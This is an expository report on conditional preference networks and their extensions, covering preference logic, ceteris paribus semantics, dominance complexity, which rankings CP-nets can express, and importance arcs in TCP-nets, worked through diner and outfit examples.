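# What conditional preference networks can and cannot express: strength of preference, ends and means, and preferences that change

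## Preferences, their strength and their reasons: the basic concepts

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact way to write down what an agent prefers when its preference on one matter depends on another, as when a diner wants white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) designed the format in *CP-nets* for uses such as product recommendation and medical decision-making, where people often lack the patience or ability to supply numbers or a detailed ranking. A CP-net records which of two outcomes is better, but not how much better, or whether the agent wants a thing for its own sake or for what it leads to. Decision theory and preference logic, the branch of logic that studies the formal properties of "better", had concepts for all of this long before CP-nets existed.

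A preference, in the sense common to both fields, is a comparison an agent makes between two things. A judgement such as "good" concerns only one thing, so an agent can prefer A to B and still think both are dreadful.

### Outcomes and variables

Preferences are usually between outcomes. An outcome is a complete description of a possible result, usually given by choosing a list of variables and assigning a value to each. Someone shopping for a table might describe the available tables by shape, wood, height and price.

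The number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of values each variable can take, so it grows very fast. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different tables, and twenty give more than a million. A shopper who compared every pair of the 1,024 tables would make 523,776 comparisons. The shopper could skip most of these by using earlier answers, but no method of pairwise comparison can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than about 8,770. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that direct assessment is usually infeasible, and that a usable description has to rely on some structure in the preferences.

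### Indifference and incomparability

The possible relations between two outcomes are easiest to define in terms of "at least as good as", written ≽. If A is at least as good as B for the agent, but B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither is at least as good as the other, A and B are incomparable. Theories of rational choice often assume completeness, which means that no two outcomes are incomparable. They usually also assume transitivity, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

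Indifference and incomparability look alike from outside, because the agent states no preference in either case. A small improvement to one option can tell them apart. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between two holidays, and the agency then takes ten euros off the price of the first. If her preferences are transitive, she must now prefer the first, because it is better than something that was exactly as good as the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Letting one small stone of the pyramids survive is an improvement, but she still cannot say which she prefers, so she was not indifferent between the two losses.

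The test depends on transitivity, which can fail for indifference. The same entry describes a row of coffee cups, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups counts them as equal, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. Somewhere along the row, a small improvement to one of two cups she counts as equal will not make her prefer it to the other, even though all the cups are comparable. The test is therefore reliable only where judging two options equally good means more than being unable to tell them apart.

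Sören Halldén, whose book *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) is the usual starting point of preference logic, distinguished two meanings of "equally good". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains, on his positive reading p and q are equally good when whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. On his negative reading, they are equally good when neither is better than the other. Unlike the positive reading, the negative reading does not distinguish incomparability from equality, so it counts the pyramids and the panda as equally good.

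A comparison between two outcomes may be missing for several reasons. The agent may have a settled preference that she could discover by thinking harder. She may be able to make up her mind in several ways, with nothing yet to decide between them. The outcomes may differ in respects that she cannot compare. Or she may rank the outcomes, but the written representation of her preferences omits the ranking. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete ranking, ties allowed, so on their account a CP-net leaves a comparison open because it lacks information, not because the agent is undecided. Calling two outcomes incomparable in a representation means only that the representation entails neither a preference nor indifference between them.

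### Rankings and strength

Numbers can represent a ranking. If a diner prefers fish to meat and meat to lentils, one can assign the dishes 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 300, 2 and 1. An ordinal utility function *u* only has to satisfy the condition that A ≻ B exactly when *u*(A) > *u*(B). Any strictly increasing transformation of *u* preserves the order, so the size of the gaps between the numbers has no meaning.

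An ordinal function of this kind exists only if the ranking is complete and transitive. With finitely many outcomes, these conditions are also sufficient, because each outcome can be assigned the number of outcomes that it is at least as good as. An incomplete ordering has only a weaker representation, a function that assigns the higher number wherever there is a strict preference but also imposes a spurious order on incomparable pairs. No single function of this weaker kind recovers the original preferences, but the set of all of them does under fairly wide conditions, because the functions agree on the original preferences and disagree on the incomparable pairs.

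Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure it, and he recommended that social scientists make only ordinal comparisons. Frank Ramsey reintroduced magnitudes in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles, an approach that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944.

Suppose the diner can choose between meat for certain and a lottery that yields fish with probability *p* and lentils otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the meat when *p* is close to 0, and she is indifferent at some point in between, say *p* = 0.7. If lentils are assigned the value 0 and fish the value 1, meat must have the value 0.7, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Another diner with the same ranking might be indifferent at *p* = 0.1, which would make meat barely better than lentils for him.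 The ranking alone cannot distinguish these two diners.

These numbers can be changed in far fewer ways than ordinal ones without misrepresenting the preferences. Multiplying the first diner's numbers by 100 and adding 20 gives 120 for fish, 90 for meat and 20 for lentils. The lottery is then worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, the same as the meat, which matches the diner's indifference between them. Squaring the original numbers instead gives 1, 0.49 and 0. The three dishes keep their order, but the lottery is now worth 0.7 and the meat 0.49, even though the diner is indifferent between them. Only a change of zero point and unit preserves every preference over lotteries. A scale with this property is an interval scale, like the Celsius scale of temperature, and it is the kind of cardinal scale that matters most for preferences.

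The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states when such a scale exists. The agent's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, meaning that no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs all others however small its probability. And they must satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). This function is unique except for its zero point and unit. The theorem therefore lets us infer strength of preference from choices, without measuring the agent's pleasure.

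Because the zero point on this scale is arbitrary, "twice as good" has no meaning, although one can still say that "the step from lentils to meat is more than twice the step from meat to fish". Someone who dislikes gambling as such will demand a high *p* before giving up the meat, even if he cares little for meat. There is an old dispute about whether differences in utility measure strength of preference alone or also reflect an attitude to risk. For a choice among outcomes that are certain, a complete ordinal ranking is enough, and Boutilier and colleagues explicitly leave risk out of their theory.

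### Ends and means

A preference for X over Y is extrinsic if an agent holds it because it believes that X makes some other desirable outcome more likely than Y does. It is intrinsic if it does not rest on other considerations. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) illustrates extrinsic preference with a person who chooses fish over meat because he believes that avoiding meat will lower his cholesterol. If he chose fish because he liked it better, his preference would be intrinsic. The distinction goes back to *The Logic of Preference* (1963) by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose example is a person who prefers claret to hock, either because it is better for her health or because she likes the taste.

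Some philosophers write "terminal" instead of "intrinsic", and some write "extrinsic" instead of "instrumental". This report uses *intrinsic* and *instrumental*. "Extrinsic" can be slightly broader than "instrumental", because von Wright's notion covers any preference that has a reason behind it, even if that reason is not a prediction about effects. An instrumental preference always involves such a prediction.

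Standard decision theory represents each separately. It assigns utilities to outcomes to express what the agent wants for its own sake. It then combines these utilities with the agent's beliefs to give each action an expected utility. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. If the agent instead believes that penicillin makes the disease worse, with the two probabilities swapped, the preference for giving it reverses but the utilities stay the same.

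This suggests that we can tell which kind of preference someone has by changing the belief and seeing whether the preference disappears. If the two diners learn that fish does nothing for cholesterol, only the second loses his reason to order it. But the test needs care. The same essay points out that a brother who wants his sister to live for her own sake would still withhold the drug if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would still value her survival as an end, but the destruction of the Earth would outweigh it. Someone who likes fish and also believes it is healthy may still prefer it after losing either reason.

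The strength of a preference is separate from the reason for it. A heart patient's preference for fish is instrumental, but it may be far stronger than any gourmet's. A CP-net would record only "fish over meat", which leaves out both the strength and the reason.

### All else being equal

Since nobody can list a full ranking, people state preferences in general terms. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife, when they needed a table for the living room, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than any square table that does not differ from it significantly in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that every round table is better than every square one. This is a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference, and Hansson thinks most of the preferences people express or act upon are of this type.

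The idea comes from Halldén and von Wright, and von Wright made it explicit in a principle he called amplification. Under this principle, to prefer p to q is to prefer p-with-r to q-with-r, and p-without-r to q-without-r, for any further matter r. If p is "round", q is "square" and r is "oak", then someone who prefers p to q must prefer a round oak table to a square oak one, and a round pine table to a square pine one. The principle holds only where r does not occur in p or q. Logicians therefore cannot freely substitute one formula for another in it, and many later axiom systems leave it out.

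The idea reached computer science in the 1990s. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) argued that general patterns of preference call for a language that can refer directly to whole classes of outcomes. They proposed grouping outcomes that are alike in the respects the comparison holds fixed, and comparing outcomes only within a group.

What counts as "equal" depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a man prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, but not when the red is poisoned and the white is not. If the variable is "my drink is poisoned", this is no counterexample, because the two drinks differ in more than colour. But if the variable is "the red bottle is poisoned", we can hold it fixed at "yes", and the preference for red fails. *Everything else being equal* (2009) contrasts the equality reading with another, "all other things being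 normal", on which poison is an exception that the speaker never meant to cover. CP-nets adopt the equality reading, so any exception has to appear as a dependence on some other variable.

With ten yes-or-no variables, the ceteris paribus statement "round over square" settles 512 comparisons, one for each combination of the other nine. But even a statement of this kind for every variable can leave most comparisons open. If the shopper has an unconditional preference on each of the ten variables, chaining the ten statements together settles only the pairs in which one table is at least as good on all ten and better on at least one. That is 58,025 pairs out of 523,776, or about one in nine. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two variables. If round is better than square and cheap better than expensive, a cheap round table is best and an expensive square one worst, but nothing follows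 about an expensive round table against a cheap square one. A complete ordinal ranking would settle that without any measure of strength, so ceteris paribus statements can leave out part of the ranking as well as the strength of the preferences.

### Four questions for any representation

According to *Von Wright's "The Logic of Preference" revisited* (2010), von Wright's book mentions that preferences have reasons and that they change, but explores neither issue thoroughly. Together with the older concerns about ranking and strength, these issues give four questions to ask about CP-nets and each of their rivals.

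1. Which rankings of outcomes can it express, and which pairs does it leave incomparable?
2. Does it record strength of preference, either as utilities that fix choices between lotteries or in some weaker form, such as the relative importance of two variables?
3. Does it separate ends from means, so that the diner who likes fish and the diner who fears for his arteries get different descriptions?
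4. What happens to it when the agent's preferences change? An agent may learn something new or acquire a new taste, and a good representation would show which of the two had occurred and which of the old preferences should survive.

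## CP-nets: what they say and which rankings they can express

A CP-net consists of a graph with one node for each variable, and a preference table for each variable. When a diner's preference about wine depends on the soup, an arrow runs from soup to wine, and soup is called a parent of wine. A variable's table has one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row orders the variable's own values from best to worst. If the variable has no parents, its table has a single row. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues introduced CP-nets in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999) and worked out most of the theory in a longer article in 2004.

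Each row is a ceteris paribus statement that applies only when the parents have certain values. "With fish soup, white over red" does not apply to dinners that start with vegetable soup. Leaving out an arrow rules out a dependence, so if soup is the only parent of wine, the diner's preference between red and white cannot depend on the main course, the dessert or anything else on the menu.

Let *u* be a combination of values for the parents of a variable *X*, and let *x* and *x′* be two values of *X*. A ranking satisfies the row "given *u*, *x* over *x′*" if it places *yux* above *yux′* for every combination *y* of values of the remaining variables. A ranking is compatible with the net if it satisfies every row of every table. The net entails a preference for one outcome over another if every compatible ranking has them in that order. If compatible rankings order two outcomes differently,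 the outcomes are incomparable in the net.

A CP-net is compact when each variable has few parents. Ten yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 40 table rows to describe preferences over 1,024 outcomes. But each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the length of a variable's table, even when the preference is simple to state. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) gives the example of an agent who wants something only if every condition on a list holds. With ten conditions, eleven short statements can express this preference, but a CP-net needs a table of 1,024 rows.

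### From tables to a ranking

The first example in Boutilier and colleagues has two variables, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup she prefers white wine to red, and with vegetable soup she prefers red to white. Four of the six possible pairs of dinners differ in only one variable, and the tables settle all four:

- fish soup with white ≻ fish soup with red (wine table)
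- vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white (wine table)
- fish soup with white ≻ vegetable soup with white (soup table)
- fish soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with red (soup table)

We can draw the four dinners as the corners of a square, with an arrow along each side from the worse dinner to the better one. Three of the arrows form a path through all four corners, which gives a complete ranking:

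fish soup, white ≻ fish soup, red ≻ vegetable soup, red ≻ vegetable soup, white

No other ranking is compatible with the tables, even though the diner never compared two dinners that differ in both soup and wine.

The second example adds a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish and does not want two fish courses in one dinner, so her preference about soup depends on the main course.

| Variable | Parent | Preference table |
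|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat ≻ fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat: fish soup ≻ vegetable soup; with fish: vegetable soup ≻ fish soup |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup: white ≻ red; with vegetable soup: red ≻ white |

There are eight dinners and 28 pairs. The tables directly settle the 12 pairs that differ in one variable, and chains of these comparisons settle 15 more. From best to worst, the order is:

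1. meat, fish soup, white
2. meat, fish soup, red
3. meat, vegetable soup, red
4. meat, vegetable soup, white, *and* fish, vegetable soup, red (incomparable)
5. fish, vegetable soup, white
6. fish, fish soup, white
7. fish, fish soup, red

The tables do not rank the dinner of meat, vegetable soup and white wine against the dinner of fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The only single change that makes the first dinner worse is replacing the meat with fish, which gives fish, vegetable soup and white wine, a dinner already below both. From the second dinner, no worsening change can bring back the meat. So no chain of worsening changes leads from either dinner to the other, and exactly two rankings are compatible with the tables, one for each order of the pair.

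The same method works for any net without cycles. An improving change moves one variable to a value that its table ranks higher, while everything else stays the same. Boutilier and colleagues prove that an acyclic net entails a preference for one outcome over another exactly when a chain of improving changes leads from the worse outcome to the better. A chain is enough because preference is transitive. If there is no chain from *o* to *o′*, some compatible ranking places *o* above *o′* without reversing any arrow, so the net does not entail a preference for *o′* over *o*. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) describes the compatible rankings as the topological sorts of the graph of single changes, which are all the orderings of the outcomes that respect every arrow.

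### Finding the best outcome

Working down the graph from parents to children finds the best outcome in an acyclic net. Each variable without parents gets its best value, and then each child gets its best value given the values its parents already have. For the three-course diner, this yields meat, then fish soup, then white wine. The procedure visits each variable once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of variables.

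It works because one can start from any outcome and carry out the same steps. Each step either leaves the outcome unchanged or improves it, and the last step always produces the same outcome, which is therefore better than every other. An acyclic net whose tables contain no ties thus has a single best outcome, even if it leaves many other pairs of outcomes unranked.

The procedure also works when circumstances fix some of the values. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the main course is fish, and the diner should have vegetable soup and red wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical records display that works this way. A physician states in advance how to display each item given the others, such as hiding the notes while the CT scan is hidden. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the system holds that choice fixed and recomputes the rest, so a summary of the notes appears.

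Finding the best outcome is harder when some combinations of values are unavailable. Suppose no restaurant in town serves fish soup with white wine. The diner then can't choose soup and wine one at a time, and a program that searches for her best available dinner may have to compare whole dinners.

### Comparing two outcomes

To show that the tables entail a preference for one outcome over another, one has to find a chain of improving changes from the worse outcome to the better one, and some improving changes lead to a dead end. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a man choosing an evening outfit prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they differ. The tables entail that he prefers a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket with white trousers and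 a red shirt. The proof first changes the jacket to black and then, since the jacket and trousers now differ, changes the shirt to white. But a search that began by changing the trousers to black, which is also an improvement, would get stuck, because the target outfit has white trousers and no improving change leads back to them.

Proofs can also be long. A variable may have to change several times, because changing its children can require it to have different values at different points in the chain. Boutilier and colleagues construct a net of five yes-or-no variables in a row, each the parent of the next, in which the shortest proof of one preference takes nine changes. The same construction with 2*k* + 1 variables takes (*k* + 1)² changes. If there is no limit on the number of parents, the length of the shortest proof may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

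How hard the comparison is depends on the shape of the graph. For yes-or-no variables, Boutilier and colleagues establish the following:

- If no variable has more than one parent, the time grows with the square of the number of variables.
- If variables may have several parents but the graph has no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, the time is still polynomial, provided that the number of parents has a fixed limit.
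- If the graph may contain such loops, but there is at most one directed path between any two variables, the problem is NP-complete. No known method for problems of this kind avoids exponential time in the worst case.

They left open how hard the problem is for acyclic nets in general. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for nets that may contain cycles. This puts it among the hardest problems that computers can solve using a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof relies on a similarity between comparing outcomes and planning. A row of a table is like an action available only under certain conditions, and a chain of improving changes is like a plan for getting from a starting state to a goal.

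These are worst cases, and later work has made many comparisons faster. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) presents an algorithm for acyclic nets that breaks a comparison into comparisons on smaller nets and can sometimes return "no" after a single check. Yaman and desJardins deal with variables that have many values. In their example, an online auctioneer accepts prices from 1 to 1,000 dollars, and prefers a cheque for anything up to 50 dollars and a credit card above that. His payment table needs only two rows, one for each price range, instead of a thousand. Yaman and desJardins show that nets of this kind are no harder to reason with than nets of yes-or-no variables with a similar graph.

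A weaker question is often enough in practice. A shop that lists products for a customer needs an order that does not contradict her stated preferences, but it does not need to prove that each product is better than the next. For an acyclic net, a quick test finds a variable on which the two outcomes differ although they agree on all its ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). If *o* has the better value there, some compatible ranking places *o* above *o′*. By repeating this test, a program can sort *m* outcomes over *n* variables in time proportional to *nm*². But the sorted list does not show which comparisons the customer's statements entail. For example, a sorted list of dinners would place meat, vegetable soup and white wine above fish, vegetable soup and red wine, although the diner's tables do not settle that pair.

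### A census for two variables

With two yes-or-no variables, we can count the rankings that a CP-net can express by going through every case. The four outcomes have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings (complete rankings without ties). To count the nets, we let each variable depend on the other, so the soup table has one row for each wine and the wine table has one row for each soup. The two options in each row can be in either order, so the four rows give 2⁴ = 16 complete sets of tables. If the two rows of a table are identical, its variable does not depend on the other one, and the arrow from the other variable can be removed.

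| Dependence between the variables | Sets of tables | Compatible rankings for each set | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One depends on the other | 8 | 1 | none |
| Neither depends on the other | 4 | 2 | one |
| Each depends on the other, consistent | 2 | 4 | two |
| Each depends on the other, inconsistent | 2 | 0 | – |

Every strict ranking settles all four comparisons that the rows record, so it is compatible with exactly one set of tables. The table covers all 24 rankings: 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 24.

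The soup-and-wine diner is an example of one-way dependence. The table shopper prefers round to square and cheap to expensive, and neither preference depends on the other variable. The only two tables the CP-net doesn't rank against each other are the expensive round one and the cheap square one.

As an example of mutual dependence, Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. This diner prefers either matched dinner to either mismatched one. The tables don't specify which matched dinner is best or which mismatched one is worst, so four rankings are compatible with them.

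If we reverse only the table for the main course, the diner wants fish with red wine and meat with white. Then fish with red is better than meat with red, fish with white is better than fish with red, meat with white is better than fish with white, and meat with red is better than meat with white. This makes meat with red better than itself, so no ranking can satisfy all the tables, even though each one is reasonable on its own.

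### When the tables fix a whole ranking

The tables fix only eight of the 24 rankings exactly. In each of these eight, any two neighbours (outcomes next to each other in the ranking) differ in just one variable. For any number of variables, a CP-net fixes a strict ranking exactly only if any two neighbours differ in just one variable.

Suppose two neighbours in a ranking differ in two or more variables. No row compares them directly, and no chain of improving changes connects them, because the chain would have to pass through a third outcome ranked between them, and there is none. If we swap the two neighbours and leave the rest of the ranking alone, the new ranking satisfies every row that the old one satisfied, so the tables do not distinguish the two rankings.

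The condition is also sufficient. If each pair of neighbours in the ranking differs in only one variable, a CP-net can make every variable depend on all the others and take its tables from the ranking. The tables then contain every comparison between neighbours, and the other comparisons follow by transitivity.

For three yes-or-no variables, this leaves 144 rankings out of 40,320, or one in 280. The condition also explains why the tables in the three-course dinner example could not give a complete ranking. A ranking of eight outcomes has seven steps. If each step changes one variable, the best and worst outcomes must differ in an odd number of variables. The diner's best dinner is meat, fish soup and white wine, and her worst is fish, fish soup and red wine. These differ in two variables, so no tables could fix a complete ranking with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

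Fargier and Mengin give a small example of a ranking that fails the condition. In terms of soup and wine, it belongs to someone who cares about the soup first and the wine second:

fish soup, white ≻ fish soup, red ≻ vegetable soup, white ≻ vegetable soup, red

The two middle dinners are next to each other in the ranking but differ in both variables, so a CP-net cannot record that the person prefers fish soup with the wrong wine to vegetable soup with the right one. This is an ordinary preference, and richer languages can express it because their statements can compare outcomes that differ in several variables at once. With no limit on the number of variables, such statements can express any ranking, but comparing outcomes becomes PSPACE-hard in general.

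Boutilier and colleagues noted in 1999 that CP-nets cannot express every ranking, even with cycles, and that "a simple counting argument" shows this. With *n* yes-or-no variables, each variable has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows, one for each combination of values of the others, and each row can have either yes or no as the preferred value. That makes 2 to the power *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of tables, against (2ⁿ)! strict rankings. For three variables there are 4,096 sets of tables and 40,320 rankings, and for four variables about 4.3 billion sets and 21 trillion rankings. A set of tables can fix at most one ranking, so some rankings are not fixed by any set. The shortfall is larger than these totals suggest, since only 144 of the 4,096 sets for three variables fix a ranking.

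### Parents take priority over children

In the soup-and-wine example, fish soup with red wine satisfies the diner's preference about soup but goes against her preference about wine. Vegetable soup with red wine does the opposite. Her tables entail that the dinner with fish soup is better, so soup matters more than wine, even though she never said so. Boutilier and colleagues show that, in general, going against the preference on a parent is worse than going against the preference on one of its children.

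The reason is the ceteris paribus reading. Giving soup no parents means that the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whenever both come with the same wine. She must therefore prefer fish soup with red to vegetable soup with red, even though red suits the vegetable soup and spoils the fish soup. If she would rather have the vegetable soup with red, her preference about soup depends on the wine, and the graph also needs an arrow from wine to soup.

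This priority has limits. The tables do not settle whether two lesser faults outweigh one greater fault. In the three-course example, this leaves open the comparison between a dinner that goes against the preference on the main course and one that goes against the preferences on both soup and wine. The tables also set no priority between variables that no directed path connects. An agent would have to state the relative importance of those variables explicitly, and a CP-net cannot record this.

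The priority can also be used to prove that every acyclic net has at least one compatible ranking. To build one, we choose a variable without parents and place all outcomes with its best value above all outcomes with its second-best value, and so on. We then order the outcomes within each group in the same way, using the remaining variables. For the three-course diner, this places every dinner with meat above every dinner with fish. Her only other compatible ranking swaps the two dinners whose order the tables leave open. So the tables allow the main course to have absolute priority but do not require it.

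### Indifference

The definition so far has assumed that each row orders the values strictly. Boutilier and colleagues also allow a row to contain ties, but a tie on a parent can make a net inconsistent. Suppose a diner is indifferent between fish soup and vegetable soup, but still wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Read ceteris paribus, her statements imply:

fish soup, white ≻ fish soup, red ~ vegetable soup, red ≻ vegetable soup, white ~ fish soup, white

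The first and last dinners are the same, so she would have to prefer that dinner to itself. No ranking is compatible with these tables, even though the graph has no cycle and what she said sounds harmless.

She is not indifferent between the soups, all else being equal, because if the soup changes and the wine stays the same, the wine no longer matches. She probably meant that the two well-matched dinners are equally good. Those dinners differ in both soup and wine, so a single row cannot compare them. The tables for mutual dependence come closer to what she meant. They leave the two matched dinners incomparable, which is compatible with a tie but does not entail one.

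An agent can safely be indifferent between two values of a parent variable if, for each setting of the other parents, each child's table gives the same preferences under both values. For example, an agent can safely express indifference between a blue and a white soup bowl if the bowl's colour does not affect which wine the agent prefers.

Entering a tie in the soup row allows changes between the two soups in both directions, while leaving the row blank allows none. With the row blank, the diner's tables are consistent and have two outcomes that nothing beats, fish soup with white and vegetable soup with red. So whether a CP-net has any compatible ranking can depend on whether a row records indifference or is missing information. The procedure for finding the best outcome still works with blank rows, but it has to branch wherever a row has no single best value, and in the worst case it lists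 every outcome.

### What cycles add

Boutilier and colleagues restrict most of their theory to acyclic nets. They argue that reasonable examples of cyclic preferences are difficult to find, because a cycle implies that all its variables are equally important, and usually they are not. They also point out that merging the variables in a cycle removes it. A single variable "soup and wine" has four values, and a table can put them in any order, including orders that separate tables cannot specify. But merging ten yes-or-no variables gives a variable with 1,024 values, and the agent must again rank every outcome. They acknowledge that cycles are the natural description in some settings, such as web page layout, where the best way to display each item depends on how its neighbours are displayed, and vice versa.

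Goldsmith and colleagues dispute how rare such preferences are, citing a diner who wants her wine and main course to match. No acyclic net yields her preferences. The example is persuasive because people commonly want two things to match, and neither has to matter more than the other.

In *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2008) measure what acyclic nets leave out. They wanted voting methods for linked questions, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool and whether it should build a tennis court. If a resident wants exactly one of the two, their preference about each depends on whether the other is built, which creates a cycle. When cycles are allowed, every strict ranking is compatible with some CP-net, because one can read the tables off the ranking. Without cycles, only 16 of the 24 rankings in the two-variable census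 are compatible with a CP-net.

For *p* yes-or-no variables, they prove that the share of strict rankings compatible with some acyclic net is at most *p*! divided by 2 to the power 2ᵖ⁻². This bound is uninformative for four variables or fewer, where it is at least 1. It is about 47 per cent at five variables, about 1 per cent at six, and less than one in 10⁷⁰ at ten. These figures treat every possible ranking as equally likely, so they do not show that few people have preferences that fit an acyclic net. Ten variables give 1,024 outcomes, and most rankings of those outcomes have no pattern that anyone could put into words. But with six or more variables, a voting method that accepts only acyclic nets excludes nearly all the rankings a voter could logically have.

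An acyclic CP-net is always consistent, but a cyclic one may not be. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking consistency is PSPACE-complete, as hard as comparing two outcomes. The procedure for finding the best outcome does not work on a cyclic net, because it sets parents before their children, which is impossible in a cycle. A cyclic net may have several outcomes that no other outcome beats, or none.

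### One choice, known results and few questions

Besides attitudes to risk, Boutilier and colleagues set aside sequences of decisions and uncertainty about what each action will lead to. Such uncertainty matters even when the tables fix a complete ranking. Suppose the soup-and-wine diner has to order her wine before she knows which soup the kitchen will send, and the two soups are equally likely. White wine will give her either the best dinner or the worst, and red will give her one of the two in between. If her four dinners, from best to worst, have utilities of 10, 3, 2 and 1, white has an expected utility of 5.5 and red 2.5, so she should order white. If the utilities are 4, 3, 2 and 0, white has an expected utility of 2 and red 2.5, so she should order red. Both sets of utilities fit her ranking, so her CP-net doesn't determine which wine she should order.

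Boutilier and colleagues accept that ceteris paribus statements are weak, but defend them on the grounds that people can supply them. They call such statements "arguably quite natural" and mention a commercial shopping guide of the time that asked customers for unconditional ones. The guide is modest evidence, and it also suggests that people can supply some rough quantitative information, because it asked for that too. A stronger argument is that a program often does not need a complete ranking. To help someone choose among the products in a database, it can begin with a few statements, discard every product that another one beats, and ask further questions only if too many remain. Boutilier and colleagues say that more specific questions make the computation easier, but that too many of them will annoy the user.

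A CP-net cannot store the answers to some questions. A waiter could ask the three-course diner whether she would rather have meat with vegetable soup and white wine or fish with vegetable soup and red wine. She could answer at once, and her answer would complete the ranking. But her tables cannot record it, because the two dinners differ in both main course and wine, and each row compares values of only one variable.

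## Adding importance between attributes: TCP-nets, conditional preference theories and lexicographic trees

A shopper who prefers round tables to square ones and cheap tables to expensive ones may find a shop that has only an expensive round table and a cheap square one. Her CP-net does not determine which of the two she prefers, but she may well be able to say that shape matters more to her than price. Several languages extend CP-nets to express statements like this, which rank attributes by importance without using numbers.

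### Importance arcs

Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add two kinds of link to a CP-net and call the result a TCP-net, short for "tradeoffs-enhanced CP-net".

An importance arc from a variable *X* to a variable *Y* means that *X* is more important than *Y*. Whenever the agent prefers *x* to *x′* given a combination *w* of values of the remaining variables, *xyw* ≻ *x′y′w* for all values *y* and *y′* of *Y*. So if two outcomes differ only in *X* and *Y*, the agent prefers the one with the better value of *X*, even if its value of *Y* is worse. The definition requires that the preference over each variable not depend on the value of the other.

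An arc from shape to price gives the shopper a complete ranking:

round, cheap ≻ round, expensive ≻ square, cheap ≻ square, expensive

No CP-net can uniquely determine this ranking. Two yes-or-no variables give four outcomes, which can be strictly ranked in 24 ways. CP-nets can uniquely determine eight of these rankings, and adding importance arcs raises the number to 16. In the other eight, the preference on each variable depends on the value of the other, as with the diner who wants her wine to match her main course. The definition of importance does not cover such a pair of variables.

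The direction of a conditional importance arc depends on the values of some other variables, which Brafman and colleagues call the selector set. A table gives the direction for each combination of those values. In one of their examples, a traveller cares more about the length of the journey than about the airline if he has to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise. In another, a smoker is flying from Israel to the United States by day. On KLM, a stop in Amsterdam matters more to him than a business-class seat, partly because the airport has a casino. On British Airways, the seat matters more because he finds it hard to smoke at Heathrow. Rows of the table can be left blank, as he does for KLM night flights.

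### What one arc settles

The man choosing an evening outfit prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and wants a white shirt when the two do not match. His CP-net determines which outfit he prefers in 24 of the 28 possible pairs. In each of the other four pairs, one outfit has a black jacket with white trousers and the other has a white jacket with black trousers.

Brafman and colleagues illustrate relative importance with a man whose only clean clothes are a velvet jacket and trousers, black and white respectively, and a silk jacket and trousers, white and black. His wife forbids him to mix velvet and silk. With an importance arc from jacket to trousers, he, or his wife if she is laying out the clothes, can choose the velvet because it includes the jacket he prefers.

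The arc directly settles the two open pairs in which both outfits have the same shirt. A third pair follows by transitivity:

black jacket, white trousers, white shirt ≻ white jacket, black trousers, white shirt ≻ white jacket, black trousers, red shirt

The fourth pair remains undecided. One outfit is a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the other is a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. The first has the better jacket, but the second has the better trousers and the shirt that suits them. An importance arc compares only two variables at a time, so it cannot determine whether the jacket matters more than the trousers and shirt together.

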